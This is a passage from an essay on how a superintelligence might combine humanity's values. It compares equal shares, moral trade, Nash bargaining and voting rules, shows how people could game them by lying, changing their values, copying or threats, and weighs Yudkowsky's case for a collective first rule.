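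Cohen's argument is persuasive for someone who needs ten times the usual amount, but much less so for someone who needs a million times as much, because making her as satisfied as the other 99 people would take about 99.99 per cent of everything. Any compensation scheme therefore needs a limit, and its designers would have to compare people's satisfaction and decide which tastes each person is responsible for. Equal shares avoid both tasks, but they leave people with unlucky tastes worse off.

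### Trading with people who want a different world

People can also trade to improve the world as they see it, which philosophers call moral trade. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example in which Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

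Trade gives people with world-directed values a peaceful way to influence what happens in other people's domains. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes someone who wants to gossip about your embarrassing secrets. You can pay him to sign an agreement to keep quiet. The campaigner against green shoes could make similar deals with the people who wear them. If there are only nine wearers, and each would stop in return for a twentieth of her share, she gets her ban and keeps 55 per cent of her resources. But a single wearer who refuses can prevent the ban. And if all 99 others wore green shoes, she could offer each of them only about a hundredth of her share.

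Trade can bring enormous gains when people care about different places. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. Suppose the utilitarians are 1% of the population, so that without trade they own a hundredth of every galaxy. If the others care almost nothing about distant galaxies, the utilitarians can exchange their share of the Milky Way for nearly all of the other galaxies, and everyone gets almost everything they want.

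The would-be sculptor could make the same exchange. But if she and the utilitarian both want the distant galaxies, they have to bid against each other, and each gets about half. More people might join the bidding after long reflection or a vast increase in wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that selfish wants can be unlimited too. Someone might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more enormous artworks than a rival has. An early deal might therefore secure more galaxies for less in return, because people with modest wants would trade most of the cosmos for a comfortable life. Once they were rich, they might want galaxies as well.

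Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains when both sides' values are linear in resources and highly specific. A hedonist who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. This works less well if the hedonist wants a particular kind of bliss that leaves no room for wisdom. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. If Annie and Bob both want as much worship as possible but of different gods, no act of worship satisfies them both. Either might gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. When no compromise is worth much to anyone, C's supporter keeps her 1 per cent but can't increase it.

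A utilitarian might see this as an immense waste. If most people spend their shares on palaces, parks and shrines, each star produces far less happiness than it could have. C's supporter could likewise say that equal shares waste 99 per cent of the stock. Averaging would waste all of it by her standards and none by the standards of A's supporters, so we can't use waste to pick a better rule unless one view has more authority than the others. Trade can reduce the waste when owners give up little by making an improvement. A minority that cares about digital minds, for instance, could pay everyone else to treat the ones they own better.

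### Paying people not to do harm

The freedom to spend a share as one likes also makes threats possible. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob probably ends up with a world he thinks is worse than one without Alice.

People with world-directed values are easy to extort, because anyone who knows what they care about also knows what to threaten. The diarist is at less risk, since other people can do little to her diary with their own shares. People who are unwilling to make threats are at a further disadvantage, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

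Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. Suppose a harm counts for 100 times as much as a benefit that uses the same resources. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would outweigh all the good produced with the other 99 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break, which would help people trade even if they don't trust each other. But they aren't sure that people with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

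The same legal system could endanger minorities. If a majority could ban whatever it didn't value, C's supporter might own a hundredth of the stock but not be allowed to use it for C.

### Shares for moral theories

Lloyd applies the same rule to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. His main example is an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations. Many people would divide the money 60 to 40, but a person who maximised expected value would usually give all of it to one cause. Lloyd treats each theory as an owner whose share of the money matches her confidence in it. The two owners may trade, but neither would gain from it here, so she splits the money 60 to 40.

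Owning a share is safer than having a chance of winning everything. Lloyd considers a case where bargaining starts from a random draw and the theory that favours global health is risk-averse. The theory ends up with about half of the money instead of 60 per cent, because a risk-averse bargainer accepts less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. A bargainer who owned 60 per cent would not face that risk. A cautious supporter of C would benefit from owning a share for the same reason.

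Contracts allow compromises like the hybrid. In another of Lloyd's examples, two equally probable theories each own 50 units of a resource. The first gets 10 from every unit spent on X and loses 10 from every unit spent on Z, while the second has the opposite values. Both get 9 from every unit spent on Y. If each spends its units on its favourite, the gains and losses cancel out and both end up with 0. If a contract commits them to spending everything on Y, both get 900.

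Contracts can also link decisions made at different times. Suppose there are 100 units to spend now and 100 later, and one theory puts most weight on the first decision while the other puts most weight on the second. In Lloyd's example, each theory scores 750 if they split both sums equally. If each gives up its half of the sum that matters less to it, both score 1,100. As in the moral parliament, such trades help people who care intensely about a single question.

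When several deals would benefit everyone, Lloyd tentatively proposes choosing among them with a rule called Position Maximin. Among the efficient deals that nobody likes less than keeping their own share, it selects the one whose lowest position in any party's ranking is as high as possible. In the running example, the possible deals put between 11.25 and 50 per cent of the stock into the hybrid and the rest into A. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, about 31 per cent, which gives C's supporter a utility of about 0.25.

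Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd, later used the Nash solution instead, with proportional shares as the fallback. That rule gave C's supporter about 0.12 in the running example. She does twice as well under Position Maximin because it gives ninety people with the same preferences no more weight than one.

Lloyd's approach suits people less well than theories when circumstances change. In one example, a theory gives up half of the first 100 units in return for a kind of insurance. There is a 20 per cent chance that another 100 units will arrive, and if they do, the other theory has promised to spend about 25 of its 50 as the first prefers. But once the units arrived, Lloyd would replace this contract with the one the theories would have made if the arrival had been certain, so the insurer would give up only about 5 units. He doesn't want old evidence to govern a person's present choices,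 and he would likewise reduce a theory's rights if the person lost confidence in it. But someone who had bought insurance from another person could fairly complain if the insurer kept the payment and honoured only a fifth of the claim.

The contracts should therefore probably remain binding in collective extrapolation. The agent enforcing them would be predictable, but its choices would depend on past agreements and might not follow one stable ranking of outcomes.

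### Things that don't divide

An equal share may be too small to buy what someone wants. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who is torn between two theories, one of which favours a career in climate research. If nobody will employ her part-time, that theory has to trade for the other theory's share of her working hours. If it has too little to trade, she earns money instead and donates that theory's share. People with a common value can pool their shares to buy something large, but someone with a unique value has nobody to pool with.

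If her project needs ten shares, she may have to gamble. She and nine others with projects of the same size could stake their shares on a lottery that gives one of them all ten. Each would have a 10 per cent chance of completing a project that none could have started alone.

Segal-Halevi notes in *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes* that when goods are indivisible, a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes may not exist, even for two people and one item. If both want the item, they will both try to buy it at any price within their equal budgets, and neither can buy it at a higher price. Giving one person a slightly larger budget creates an equilibrium, since only that person can afford a price between the two budgets. But the other person then gets nothing because of a tiny difference in income.

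Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery in which each party's chance of deciding equals its share, and letting the parties sign contracts before the draw. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can block the water from one shaft, which saves all the animals there and loses those in the other, or block neither, which saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. You think two theories are equally likely: one values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between saving the giraffes and saving the canaries has an expected value of 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so the parties representing the two theories would both agree to that rather than toss the coin.

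Sometimes the theories have nothing to agree on. Suppose you have 10 per cent confidence in a theory that requires you to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Under the lottery, there is a 10 per cent chance that you push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version in which you take the option most likely to win the lottery. That version would remove C's one per cent chance, as counting the votes does in the moral parliament.

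### Equal shares for whom?

The market works just as well with unequal shares. *Matching Markets* (2021) describes the general case, in which each person's budget sets the weight of their utility in the Nash product. Neither market theory nor bargaining theory shows that the budgets should be equal.

The case for equal shares is strongest for things that nobody made. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* discusses the principle that the monetary value of the planet's natural resources belongs equally to all its people. This principle extends easily to unclaimed stars, but less easily to factories, savings or the superintelligence itself.

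In a comment on Arbital's article about CEV, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists rival proposals for whose values to count and how much. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive. Bob would include every creature whose values an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers weights that match people's current influence, and Dennis wants to include everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. Christiano doesn't think any of these is so obviously natural that people couldn't argue for another.

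Arbital's case for counting the living is partly practical. They are the people who could oppose the project, and "everyone alive" is a simple rule. It includes young children and isolated tribes, who have no say over the project but will have to live in the resulting future. The dead can't object, and living people can decide to include them if they would want to after extrapolation. The article makes a similar argument about animals, and adds that their extrapolated preferences might be very strange.

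Christiano replies that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight the plan. Equal weights would take away most of the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. He asks what a person who became dictator of the world tomorrow should do to treat everyone decently. People would have reasonable objections both to redistributing all resources equally and to leaving everything as it is.

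The choice also determines which values are rare. A wish to honour an ancient god might have a handful of supporters among the living and millions among the dead. Its supporters could build a few temples under Alice's proposal, but might own a noticeable part of outer space under Dennis's.

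## Can people game a rule that reads their values instead of asking for them?

Every rule so far depends on what people want, so someone may gain by making the agent think they want something else. If the agent asks, people can lie. A superintelligence that read values from people's minds wouldn't fall for lies, but people could still change their values before it read them.

### Voting rules that reward lying

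A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof. Among rules that pick a winner from everyone's rankings without using chance, and that allow at least three options to win, the only strategyproof ones are dictatorships, in which the same person always gets their way.

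Lotteries allow a little more. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that every strategyproof rule for turning people's rankings into probabilities is a random mixture of "unilateral" rules, which respond to only one person's ranking, and "duple" rules, which can only choose between two fixed options. If an option everyone ranks first must also win for certain, duple rules are excluded, because everyone might favour a third option, and each unilateral rule has to pick its one person's favourite. That leaves only random dictatorship, in which one person is drawn, possibly with unequal chances, and their favourite wins. Aanund Hylland later showed that the same holds when people can also report how strong their preferences are.

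C's supporter has no reason to lie under random dictatorship, and she keeps her 1 per cent chance of the whole stock. But nobody ranks the hybrid first, so no dictator picks it, even though all hundred people would prefer the earlier mixture of A and the hybrid to the draw. The rule also has to choose for people who have several equal favourites, and *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of doing this is both efficient and strategyproof.

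### What a lie can gain

Nash bargaining found a compromise through the hybrid, but it also rewards lying. If the fallback was an idle stock, half the stock went to A and half to the hybrid, which gave A's supporters a utility of 0.9 and everyone else 0.4. Suppose A's ninety supporters now claim to rate the hybrid at 0.5 of their favourite instead of 0.8. The rule then maximises

(1 − 0.5*h*)⁹⁰(0.8*h*)¹⁰,

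which is largest when 45/(1 − 0.5*h*) = 10/*h*. The solution is *h* = 0.2, so the hybrid gets a fifth of the stock instead of half. A's supporters still really rate it at 0.8, so their true utility is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Everyone else falls to 0.16.

The lie works because the agent overestimates how much A's supporters lose from each bit of hybrid. They would gain most by rating the hybrid at about 0.11, which would give them 0.98 and everyone else 0.09. If they called the hybrid worthless, they would get only 0.94, because the agent would put some of the stock directly into B. A single supporter of A who claimed a rating of 0.5 while the others told the truth would gain only about 0.002, but each of the ninety has that small reason to lie.

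This trick doesn't work for C's supporter. If she claims to care only about C, the agent gives C its one per cent but puts less into the hybrid, and her utility drops from 0.4 to 0.37.

Averaging can reward lying even more. When everyone rated the hybrid at 0.95, averaging put the whole stock into it. If A's supporters claimed to rate it at 0.5, the hybrid's total would drop to 54.5, below A's 90, and the whole stock would go to A. Their true utility would rise from 0.95 to 1, and everyone else's would fall from 0.95 to 0.

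### Ballots with only yes and no

Asking people for less detail does not fully solve the problem of lying. Suppose people only approve or disapprove of each use of the resources, so they can't exaggerate the strength of a preference, and a person's utility is the fraction of the resources that goes to uses they approve of. Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, prove that with at least six people and four uses, no rule can always be efficient and strategyproof and also give every person some resources for a use they approve of.

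In a later talk with the same title, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) give a much shorter proof for rules that treat all people alike and all uses of the money alike. It needs only five people, who could be dividing a city's budget.

| Resident | Approves of |
|---|---|
| Ann | Library |
| Ben | Library, pool |
| Cal | Library, theatre |
| Dot | Park, pool |
| Eve | Library, park |

If the park and the pool swapped names, Ben and Eve would swap ballots and nothing else would change, so the rule must give the park and the pool equal shares. Dot approves only of these two, so both must get some money. Eve doesn't approve of the pool, so her utility is below 1.

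Now suppose Eve claims to approve of the theatre and the park. The pool and the theatre are then interchangeable, so they must get equal shares. If those shares were above zero, the city could move the pool's money to the library and the theatre's to the park. According to the ballots, Ann would gain and nobody would lose. An efficient rule therefore gives the pool and the theatre nothing, and gives the whole budget to the library and the park. Eve really likes both, so her lie raises her utility to 1.

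Without the assumption of equal treatment, the proof is far longer. The one Brandl and colleagues found by computer uses 386 sets of ballots. The proof requires the rule to prevent only lies that take someone from nothing to something, or from less than the whole budget to all of it, so even a rule that prevented no other lies would violate one of the other conditions.

### Fair shares

The theorem is discouraging because its fairness condition is so weak. A single penny for the pool would be enough for Dot. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, define several stronger conditions:

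- Individual fair share: each of *n* people gets a utility of at least 1/*n*.
- Unanimous fair share: if a tenth of the people have identical preferences, each of them gets at least 0.1, and likewise for a group of any other size.
- Average fair share: if a tenth of the people all approve of some use, their average utility is at least 0.1, even if they disagree about everything else.
- Core fair share: no group could do better by taking its proportional part of the resources and spending it alone.

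In the running example without the hybrid, each person approves of only one use. Unanimous fair share therefore requires at least 90 per cent for A, 9 for B and 1 for C, which is the same as proportional survival.

The main strategyproof rule that meets some of these conditions is the conditional utilitarian rule, a variant of random dictatorship. Each person controls an equal part of the budget. It goes to whichever of the uses they approve of has the most approvals overall, and the rule splits it equally if there is a tie. On the city's ballots, averaging, the conditional utilitarian rule and Nash bargaining give these results:

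| Rule | Library, park, pool, theatre (per cent) | Eve's utility if honest | Eve's utility if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 80, 10, 10, 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nash | 74, 13, 13, 0 | 0.87 | 1 |

Averaging is efficient and, with these ballots, strategyproof, but it leaves Dot with nothing. The Nash rule is efficient and meets all four fair-share conditions, but Eve gains by lying. The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof and meets individual and unanimous fair share, but it isn't always efficient. For example, if Eve's false ballot were honest, the rule would put 60 per cent into the library, 20 into the park and 10 each into the pool and the theatre. Ann would prefer 70 per cent for the library and 30 for the park, and nobody else would be worse off.

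That loss can grow with the population. *Fair mixing* proves a limit on the loss, which implies that no other division among a hundred people could give everyone twice as much. In the paper's worst case for eight billion people, another division could give everyone more than 600 times as much. But in simulations with up to twenty people and random ballots, the conditional utilitarian rule produced slightly more total utility than the Nash rule.

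Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that under the Nash rule, nobody can more than double their utility by lying, and no group can more than double every member's utility by lying together. The proof for a single liar divides each person's utility after the lie by their utility before it. These ratios add up to at most *n*, by the same inequality that guaranteed everyone 1/*n* of their maximum gain. The honest people's ratios add up to more than *n* − 2, so the liar's ratio must be less than 2. The paper also shows that no rule meeting average fair share can guarantee a lower limit. In its experiments, somebody could gain by lying under the Nash rule on almost every set of ballots, but the gains were small.

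This limit restrains liars much more than it protects honest people. When A's supporters lied about the hybrid, they gained less than 7 per cent, but everyone else lost 60 per cent. The proof also assumes that no one reports an outcome as worse than the fallback. C's supporter could claim that leaving the stock idle is better than any division that gives C less than nine tenths of it. If the agent believed her, it would have to give C at least that much, and her utility would rise from 0.4 to at least 0.9.

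### Changing the values themselves

A superintelligence that reads values accurately would know that A's supporters rate the hybrid at 0.8 and that Eve doesn't care for the theatre. But A's supporters could train themselves to like the hybrid less before the superintelligence read their values.

If they really came to rate it at 0.5, the agent would again put a fifth of the stock into it. A's supporters would then have a utility of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 by their new standards, the same as before, but 0.96 by their old ones. The tactic therefore has no appeal for people who only want to end up satisfied, but it does appeal to people who would accept a change in themselves to get the world they want. The would-be sculptor of stars might be one of them.

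Averaging gives people the strongest reasons to train themselves in this way. If everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, a campaigner who cares only about green shoes can outweigh up to a thousand wearers, so anyone with a cause has a reason to stop caring about everything else. If tastes are private and have diminishing returns, people who are easy to satisfy get more resources, which rewards anyone who learns to get more out of what they receive. Under a rule that requires agreement, people gain by becoming unwilling to compromise.

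Equal shares leave much less room for gaming, because changing your values doesn't change the size of your share. It can change how much you get with that share, since you can get more of something when few others want it. The rule therefore gives people who want a satisfying life some reason to cultivate unusual tastes, which would make them more different from one another.

It may be easier to change other people's values than your own. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Other examples are religious conversion by conquest and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Some of these changes were for the better.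 But in each case, people who first conformed under pressure, or their descendants, came to hold the new values sincerely, so an agent that read their minds afterwards would find no lie.

If A's supporters convert B's nine supporters before the agent reads anyone's values, the Nash rule with an idle stock as the fallback puts only 5 per cent of the stock into the hybrid. A's original supporters rise from 0.9 to 0.99. C's supporter, whom nobody tried to convert, falls from 0.4 to 0.04 because she has lost her allies.

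Parents can do the same to their children. Extrapolation might undo some of it, since a person who learned how and why others had shaped their values might reject those values. But everyone gets their first values from somebody, and many people know exactly how their parents raised them and are glad of it. Adler's two art lovers would presumably keep their tastes if they learned that their parents had chosen their nursery paintings for strategic reasons.

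### Making more people who agree with you

Children take years to raise and may disagree with their parents. But if minds could run as software, a person could quickly make thousands of exact copies of herself. Suppose C's supporter copies herself, every copy counts as a full person, and there is no hybrid.

| Rule | C's share with 1 supporter | With 10 | With 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict intersection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
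| Averaging | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Nash, with an idle stock as the fallback | 1% | 9.2% | 47.9% |
| Parliament, most votes wins, no deals | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal share for each copy | 1% | 9.2% | 47.9% |

Copying does the most damage under averaging and in the parliament, because the first group to outnumber A takes everything. Under proportional rules, each copy brings a small gain, so everyone has a reason to start copying and no obvious point at which to stop. If all hundred people made the same number of copies, their shares would not change and the copies would waste resources. Strict intersection is immune to copying because one objector already has as much power as a million.

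*Fair mixing* treats the gain from extra supporters as a virtue. It requires that anyone who isn't already fully satisfied gains by voting, because otherwise people will feel that their votes don't count and stay at home. The Nash rule and the conditional utilitarian rule both meet this requirement. But the gain from extra supporters becomes a weakness when people can manufacture voters, because it gives them a reason to do so.

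The egalitarian rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the running example, it gives each use a third of the stock however many supporters that use has, so adding an exact copy of C's supporter changes nothing. But she could make copies that differ slightly from her. If there were ten of her, each devoted to a different version of C, together they would get ten twelfths of the stock, and A's ninety supporters would share one twelfth.

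A better defence is to make copies divide the original's weight. Under equal shares, ten copies of C's supporter would split her hundredth of the stock. Under the Nash rule, the agent could raise each copy's utility to the power of one tenth. Copying then gains nothing, and C's supporter still gets her one per cent. But a copy may soon become a separate person, and it would have a tenth of other people's influence because of something its original did. The same rule applied to ordinary families would give an only child more influence than a child with nine siblings.

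### Building a threat

Nash bargaining is especially vulnerable to threats, because its result depends on what would happen if people failed to agree. An agent that reads minds wouldn't be fooled by a bluff, but someone could still make a real threat by building a machine that carries it out automatically.

Suppose the fallback is whatever would actually happen without a deal. At first, the stock would sit idle. A's supporters then build a machine that would leave the other ten people at a utility of −1 if the talks failed, without affecting A's supporters. The ten now gain a lot from any agreement, so the Nash rule gives the whole stock to A, and C's supporter falls from 0.4 to 0.

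If she builds the machine instead and aims it only at A's supporters, the rule maximises

(2 − 0.2*h*)⁹⁰(0.8*h*)¹⁰,

and the whole stock goes to the hybrid. Her utility doubles to 0.8, while A's supporters drop from 0.9 to 0.8. If she had aimed it at B's supporters as well, she would have ended up with only about 0.23, because they would have become desperate for a deal too and stopped pressing for more of the hybrid.

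Threats therefore help whoever can build the most frightening machine, which will sometimes be a lone fanatic but more often a rich, well-organised group. The agent could remove the incentive to build such machines by using a fallback that nobody's preparations can affect, such as a proportional division of the stock. But C's supporter does badly with that fallback, getting only about 0.12.

A machine of this kind is useless in a moral parliament that bargains from a random draw, because only what a delegate would vote for matters. To frighten the other delegates, someone would have to become a person who truly wants to hurt people. Arbital's warning about this kind of parliament concerned people who sincerely want harm, rather than those who use it as a negotiating tactic. But a person who could edit their own mind might adopt the desire as a tactic and end up sincerely having it.

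Averaging has no fallback to make worse, so this kind of threat gains nothing under it.

### Fixing a date

The obvious defence against copying and conversion is a cut-off date. The agent would count only the people alive on that date and extrapolate the values they held then, so nothing anyone did later would change the result.

If people knew about the date in advance, they would do their copying and converting before it, and they could also kill their opponents. The date should therefore lie in the past, before anyone had a reason to prepare. But Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004, so a date safely before that would leave out everyone born since. The agent would also have to reconstruct what people used to value from memories and records. It would find plenty of evidence of widely shared values, but perhaps none of a value that one person held and seldom mentioned. It would therefore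 be most likely to miss the values of the people this defence is meant to protect.

A fixed date also leaves people free to argue about whom to count. Under strict intersection, a plan can go ahead once its only objector is left out, so its supporters have a reason to exclude holdouts. Under averaging, adding or removing a few people usually changes nothing, but if 51 people favour one use and 49 another, three more supporters for the smaller side would move the entire stock to that side's use. Proportional rules give people less reason to fight over whom to count, because adding or removing one person in that group changes the shares by only about a hundredth.

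### Deleting the strategy

Arbital suggests a more direct defence as part of its plan to let the people who built the AI approve or reject everyone else's extrapolated volition. Extrapolated people might know about this check in advance and tone down their wishes to pass it. The AI would therefore delete any worry about the check and extrapolate them without it. Otherwise the prospect of the check could influence the result even if nobody rejected anything.

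The builders might reject an acceptable future because they expected to like the next attempt better, so the AI removes that consideration from their reasoning too. They then judge only whether the proposed future is too horrible to allow.

This might work well for tactics that people would adopt during the extrapolation itself. In Nash bargaining, for example, it could stop A's extrapolated supporters from deciding to dislike the hybrid once they saw how the rule worked. It would be harder to apply to sincere compromise. A man might moderate his demands partly to avoid a veto and partly because he had come to see the other side's point, and the AI would have to delete one motive without damaging the other.

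The device doesn't cover anything people did before the extrapolation began. One could extend it so that the agent also reversed any change a person had made to their own values to influence the outcome. A superintelligence that could read minds might find the plan in the person's memory, unless they had arranged to forget it. But if parents raised a daughter to support C so that C would get a larger share, the strategy was theirs, and she has no strategic thought to delete. The agent could ignore her value because of her parents' motives, but then she would lose her say over the future for something she didn't do.

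## Should the first rule be collective or individual?

Before the agent has any rule for combining people's wishes, somebody must decide whom to count, from what date, and how to treat values that people adopted as a tactic. In practice, that would be the people who build the superintelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't expect them to find the best rule. He wants a first rule good enough for the superintelligence to work out which rule humankind would prefer, so that the preferred rule can replace it.

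One candidate for the first rule is to give every person a domain or a share, and let those who like collective decisions make them together. Yudkowsky rejects this, for reasons that come down to four steps:

1. The designers will probably make mistakes, so people need a way to correct the first rule later.
2. If the first rule is collective, people can use it to set up individual domains.
3. If the first rule is individual, people have no way to change how the designers drew the domains or how the domains affect one another.
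4. The designers should therefore start with a collective rule, even if individual domains would make a better final arrangement.

He compares switching from a collective rule to an individual one with going through a one-way hatch. If the hatch opened only in the other direction, he would recommend starting with an individual rule. His argument therefore depends on which mistakes people could undo, and he doesn't claim that majorities are wise.

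### Can separate people redraw their boundaries?

The third step is too strong as it stands. Suppose the designers give a hundred people a planet each, and ninety-nine of them turn out to be lonely. Those ninety-nine can pool their planets and govern them by majority vote. The only thing they can't do is include the hundredth person against her will. Much of what an individual start rules out is imposing collective decisions on people who refuse them, which is what someone with a rare self-regarding value hopes to avoid.

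Other mistakes are harder to correct. If the designers' rules let people torture the minds they create, a torturer would have to consent to any change. The designers would also need to define "individual" correctly on the first attempt. Yudkowsky points out that under a collective rule, a majority could later extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

The designers could allow people to change the boundaries by unanimous consent, but among eight billion people somebody would almost certainly object. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a similar difficulty for landowners who try to impose one regulation on all their separate plots, because somebody will always have a reason not to go along.

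A lower threshold would make changes easier but would remove C's protection. In the running example without the hybrid, suppose each person owns a hundredth of the stock and a 99 per cent vote can change who owns what. The ninety-nine supporters of A and B can then vote to take C's hundredth and split it between their own uses. They all gain from this, so only requiring unanimity protects C.

### Would a majority give up its power?

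The second step is true, but it describes only what a collective rule permits. In the running example, equal shares produce a lower total than giving everything to A, so an agent that averages would never replace averaging with equal shares. A majority vote would also reject the switch, because each of A's ninety supporters would lose a tenth of their utility.

This problem arises with any rule that picks the outcome scoring highest by some standard, because no replacement can lead to an outcome that scores higher by the same standard. Letting the first rule choose its successor therefore doesn't help C if the first rule gives C nothing. A's supporters might give up some of the stock if they valued fairness for its own sake, but then their values, rather than the rule's reversibility, would protect C.

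Yudkowsky hopes, and guesses, that humankind's first extrapolated decision would include a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound every later system even if people changed their minds. But he also admits that a majority might exclude a minority, or make sure that it grew up as selfish as the majority. The effects of a collective start could therefore be irreversible too, because an excluded minority couldn't vote itself back in, and one whose values had changed might not want the old ones back.

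The designers could start with a collective rule that forbids anyone to remove a person from the count or to alter a person's values without consent. Yudkowsky would object that such protections are also hard to reverse, and that he would get some of them wrong. A permanent right to be counted could be disastrous under a rule that gives fanatics too much leverage, as a parliament that bargains from a random draw does. Under other rules, wrongly counting someone seems much less serious than wrongly excluding them. The protection would still be modest, since C's supporter would keep her vote but lose every time by ninety to ten.

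### The baby who doesn't want to grow up

Infants are Yudkowsky's best example for starting with a collective rule. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. The plan to grow up comes from the baby's genes and parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might produce a sort of super-infant that never became an ordinary human. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise have no wish for what most of us would call a rescue.

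Under an individual first rule, outside considerations would affect a baby's future only if the baby's own extrapolated wishes gave them weight. By choosing this rule, the designers would answer a deep moral question that people could answer themselves under a collective rule. People might require every mind to reach some minimum standard, so that a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. Yudkowsky allows that a later civilisation might be appalled that he ever considered overruling infants, in which case the majority could let infants go their own way.

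The example shows that a system of domains needs some outside rule about who is ready to run one, but not that the majority needs power over everything else. A rule about guardianship would be enough, and societies that mostly leave adults alone already have such rules.

A minimum standard for minds could also endanger people with rare values. To most people, a woman who wants to live alone on a planet and never speak to anyone might look as unfinished as the contented baby. Unlike the baby, she has views about her own development, and extrapolation has already taken them into account. A standard that applied only to minds without such views would leave her alone, but a majority could adopt a broader one that applied to her too.

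### An argument with a libertarian

Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, was uncomfortable that an extrapolated majority could overrule individuals. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that if most people don't, the majority might win. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

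Yudkowsky pointed out that this was already an individual rule. Rovner concluded that he must be a pure libertarian and said libertarianism means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind." Rovner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion, even given the argument about reversibility. He once held a similar view and ruled out the slightest effect on anyone without their consent. He later came to think that a world without such effects would lose much of human nature, including some of its better parts. He was no longer sure, so he wanted to leave the question to humankind.

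But leaving it to humankind also imposes something. Bader observes in *The framework for utopia* that any system for regulating separate communities imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different system. Rovner's rule still lets people who want to live by majority decision do so with anyone willing to join them, whereas under Yudkowsky's a person who wants to be left out needs the majority's permission. Rovner has the better case for self-regarding values. His rule is much worse for anyone who wants to protect beings without domains of their own, because the people who harm those beings can refuse to join.

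Thomas Cederborg makes a broader version of Rovner's complaint in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. If an AI does what a group of billions wants, other people will almost entirely determine which wishes it adopts about one member, Steve, however it defines the group's wishes. Cederborg considers this an extreme risk to any individual. His fix gives Steve a say over those wishes, and he argues that any adequate fix would produce an AI that no longer simply does what a group wants. If this protection requires a collective vote first, Steve depends on the billions to grant it.

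### When most people are selfish

The people who build the AI might hold minority values. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would cheerfully choose a world in which they had rights but could own and hurt artificial people. The AI's builders belong to the other 10 per cent and find this horrifying.

The sponsors' usual reasons for letting everyone decide fail in this scenario. Fairness to the 90 per cent conflicts with fairness to the artificial people. Denying the 90 per cent a say wouldn't betray supporters, because they never supported the project. The sponsors have no reason to treat the result as wiser than their own judgement, since they would still reject it after their own values were extrapolated. A parliament wouldn't help, because the 90 per cent enjoy being masters too much to trade that power away.

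Arbital's answer is the contributors' veto mentioned earlier. Each contributor's weight might depend on what they did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. If the contributors reject everyone's combined wishes, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore others if given unchecked power.

This filter is meant to be a kind of poetic justice. Someone who thinks the powerful may ignore everyone else has no grounds to complain if the contributors ignore that part of his values. If the contributors also reject the second result and the AI shuts down, they can say that fairness never obliged them to let others use their work against them.

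This check could save the artificial people, but it does much less for rare values. A value shared by one person in a million has about 8,000 holders worldwide. If a project had a thousand contributors chosen at random, the chance that any of them held the value would be about one in a thousand. Real contributors aren't a random sample, so the check would favour whatever values are common among AI researchers and their funders.

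A contributor with a rare value would still need the others to agree, since the veto is a collective decision. The contributors are also supposed to veto a future only if it is too horrible to allow, and a world that gives everything to A would probably seem horrible only to people who care about B or C.

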